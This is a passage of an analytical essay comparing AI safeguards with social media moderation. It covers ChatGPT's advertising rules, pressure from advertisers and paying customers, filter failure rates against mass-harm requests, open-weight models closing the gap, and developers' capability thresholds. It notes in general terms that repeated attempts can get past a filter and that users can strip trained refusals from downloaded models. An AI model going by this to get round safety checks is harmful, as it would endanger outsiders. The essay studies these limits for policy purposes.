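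Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company's total revenue in October was running at about $50 billion a year and that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, most of it now comes from business customers (*OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*). On those figures, advertising is about 2% of revenue, or somewhat more if it has kept growing since August. If every advertiser left for a month, OpenAI would lose about $83 million of more than $4 billion in revenue that month. Facebook survived a boycott while earning nearly all its revenue from advertising, so advertisers have little hope of forcing OpenAI to do anything for now.

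#### What may appear beside an advertisement

OpenAI has nevertheless adopted many of the rules that advertisers wanted from YouTube. The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) prohibits advertisements in conversations about weapons, fraud, hacking, terrorism or political campaigning, and in those with requests to get round safety controls. Eligible advertisers can name additional phrases to avoid (OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*), and in October the company announced it was developing ways to measure brand suitability (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)).

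Like demonetisation, these rules keep advertisers away from objectionable material without requiring the company to stop producing it. If software can recognise a request for help with fraud well enough to withhold an advertisement, the chatbot should often refuse the request too. But a wrongly withheld advertisement costs a few cents, while a wrong refusal annoys a customer, so it makes sense to withhold advertising on weaker evidence. A company could still be tempted to withhold advertising and do nothing more, since that will satisfy the advertisers.

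Some of the rules protect users as well as brands. OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of conversations about grief, loneliness, serious money trouble, suicide or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A mattress company might be willing to advertise to someone who can't sleep after a bereavement, but the policy would prevent it. The policy also means OpenAI earns no advertising income directly from such a conversation. This is a sensible precaution, given that a former OpenAI researcher who resigned over the advertisements warned that people's private fears made them open to manipulation (AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*).

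OpenAI has already loosened its rules on advertisements in ChatGPT. It first promised that they would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health, or politics". In April 2026 it stopped excluding medical, legal and financial advice by default. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Marketing Brew, for *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, that advertisements might now appear with general questions about diet or budgeting. The company had said in February that it would "expand responsibly" into sensitive subjects, so the change was not sudden. But it came within about two months of launch, and the launch announcement still contained the old promise in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

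The same article reports that advertisements appeared on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts tested by SE Ranking, a company that sells advertising data. This doesn't show that advertisements reached people discussing an illness, because SE Ranking chose commercial prompts, and nobody outside the company can check how many of them came under OpenAI's rules.

Advertisers can't check either, because they receive only totals such as views and clicks and have no access to conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026). The reporter who set off the 2017 boycott only had to look at public videos. He would have to hold the conversation himself to find something similar in ChatGPT, and OpenAI could reply that his example was contrived. Advertisers would also find it harder to act together, because Omnicom, WPP and Dentsu,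 which all took part in the first tests, now operate under Federal Trade Commission orders that limit joint decisions about brand safety.

#### What paying customers want

Subscribers and business customers give a company different reasons to be careful. Extreme posts can drive moderate users off a social network, but chatbot users never see each other's conversations, so they have no reason to leave when a stranger uses the chatbot for fraud. They will leave if it refuses their own reasonable questions, and complaints about such refusals preceded OpenAI's decision in late 2025 to relax restrictions for adults.

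A bank that puts a model in its app cares about safety because an offensive answer would embarrass the bank and might break the law. The bank can also take its contract to a competitor, and a large contract is worth more than the views of many individual users. This may well make AI companies more careful than platforms about the answers that business customers will see. The bank has no similar reason to care whether the model helps someone else write phishing emails, unless those emails reach its own customers.

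Pressure from advertisers mostly led social media platforms to build safeguards that were good enough to protect reputations. AI companies that earn their revenue from customers face pressure from those customers instead, which also covers only some harms. On balance, this probably makes safeguards built in reaction to incidents a little weaker against harms to outsiders and stronger against harms to paying customers.

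### When one failure is too many

Platforms can tolerate failures of most safeguards because each failure does little harm. A filter that stops 99% of 10,000 nuisance attempts, such as requests for spam, lets through 100. These annoy people, but the developer can study them and improve the filter. If the next version catches half of what this one missed, 50 of the next 10,000 attempts will get through.

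Now suppose 100 people ask for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. The same filter would let one request through on average, and the developer might learn of the mistake only from news reports of an attack.

| Share of attempts the filter stops | Failures in 10,000 nuisance attempts | Expected failures in 100 attempts at mass harm | Chance of at least one such failure |
|---|---|---|---|
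| 99% | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

The last column assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, so a filter that stops 99% of attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Real attackers try again, and someone who makes ten separate attempts has almost a 10% chance of getting past such a filter, which is one reason developers also ban accounts. But an attacker who gets past the filter still needs materials, skill and luck to cause a disaster, and the answer they get may be wrong.

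Purely reactive safeguards work much less well against severe harms, such as weapons development, than against spam, because acting after the fact does little to limit the damage. Deleting a hateful post stops more people from seeing it, but if an AI developer closes an account after the user has learned how to make a weapon, the user still has that knowledge.

AI systems differ from platforms less than it seems, because platforms can also act too late to undo harm, as Facebook did in Myanmar. AI companies can also learn before a disaster by studying failed attempts at misuse, running tests with people who try to break the safeguards, and treating minor incidents as warnings. These are still reactions to known failures, but they come before the most serious harm. They help only if the small failures resemble the large one. For example, a filter improved through thousands of spam requests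 may still be poor at catching dangerous requests about virology.

### Where a refused user can go

Someone who leaves Twitter for a fringe site loses most of their audience, whereas a ChatGPT user who switches to another model loses only the difference in capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

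A reactive safeguard has little time to work before open-weight models catch up. Suppose people misuse a dangerous ability of a new closed model, the misuse is discovered two months after release, and the developer needs another month to fix it. On average, an open-weight model with similar ability would appear about a month after the fix. Users could download that model, remove any refusals trained into it, and run it where nobody could monitor them. Its developer could not recall those copies after a later incident.

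Sites that distribute models can make them harder to get. Gahntz reports that when Hugging Face blocked downloads of the model trained on 4chan posts, it said it had found no licence or form of restricted access that would limit the model to research. Such a site is in a similar position to Google's app store, but people can still share model files without it.

How much this matters depends on more than the average lag. Open-weight models may be further behind in some dangerous skills than in general ability, particularly if their developers leave hazardous material out of the training data. The largest ones also need computers that few people own, though a group with money can rent them. Many people who get a refusal will give up, as many banned users do in the displacement studies. Four months can also be useful if others use the time to, for example, fix a software vulnerability before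 anyone with an open-weight model can exploit it.

Users' ability to switch to another model still makes reactive safeguards less effective for AI than for social media, mainly against capable and determined people. Safeguards that do not depend on the model, such as checks by companies that sell dangerous biological materials, would keep working wherever the advice came from.

### Thresholds set in advance

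AI developers have one kind of safeguard that platforms never really had, the capability threshold. This is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to adding stronger protection. The developer describes a danger, such as enabling a person with little training to make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for that ability before release.

In July 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its new ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it couldn't rule this out. It therefore switched on the safeguards it had planned for a model with that capability, before any attack had occurred. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, also applies thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

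No major social media platform is known to have set a level of danger in advance and promised to hold back a product that reached it. Facebook prepared its "break the glass" measures before the 2020 election, but it had already seen what could go wrong in earlier elections. The risk assessments under the Digital Services Act mostly concern services that hundreds of millions of people already use.

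Thresholds partly address the problem of severity because they can trigger safeguards before the first failure. But a company chooses which dangers its thresholds cover. Thresholds for weapons did not protect teenagers who talked to chatbots about suicide, and safeguards for those teenagers came after deaths and lawsuits. The company usually also designs the tests, judges the results and decides whether the protection is strong enough, much as Meta writes its own rules and measures how well it enforces them.

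An AI developer can also change its own safety commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

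A serious argument for Anthropic's policy change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, leaving the world no safer. Meta's settlement with the states allows for a similar worry about rivals, but a court can enforce that settlement, while Anthropic could revise its own policy without anyone's permission. The new condition is also likely to release Anthropic from having to pause when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

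The thresholds remained after Anthropic dropped the pledge, and the company still paused some of its work after the incidents of 2026. But it paused in response to breaches that had already happened, whereas the old pledge would have required it to stop before one occurred.
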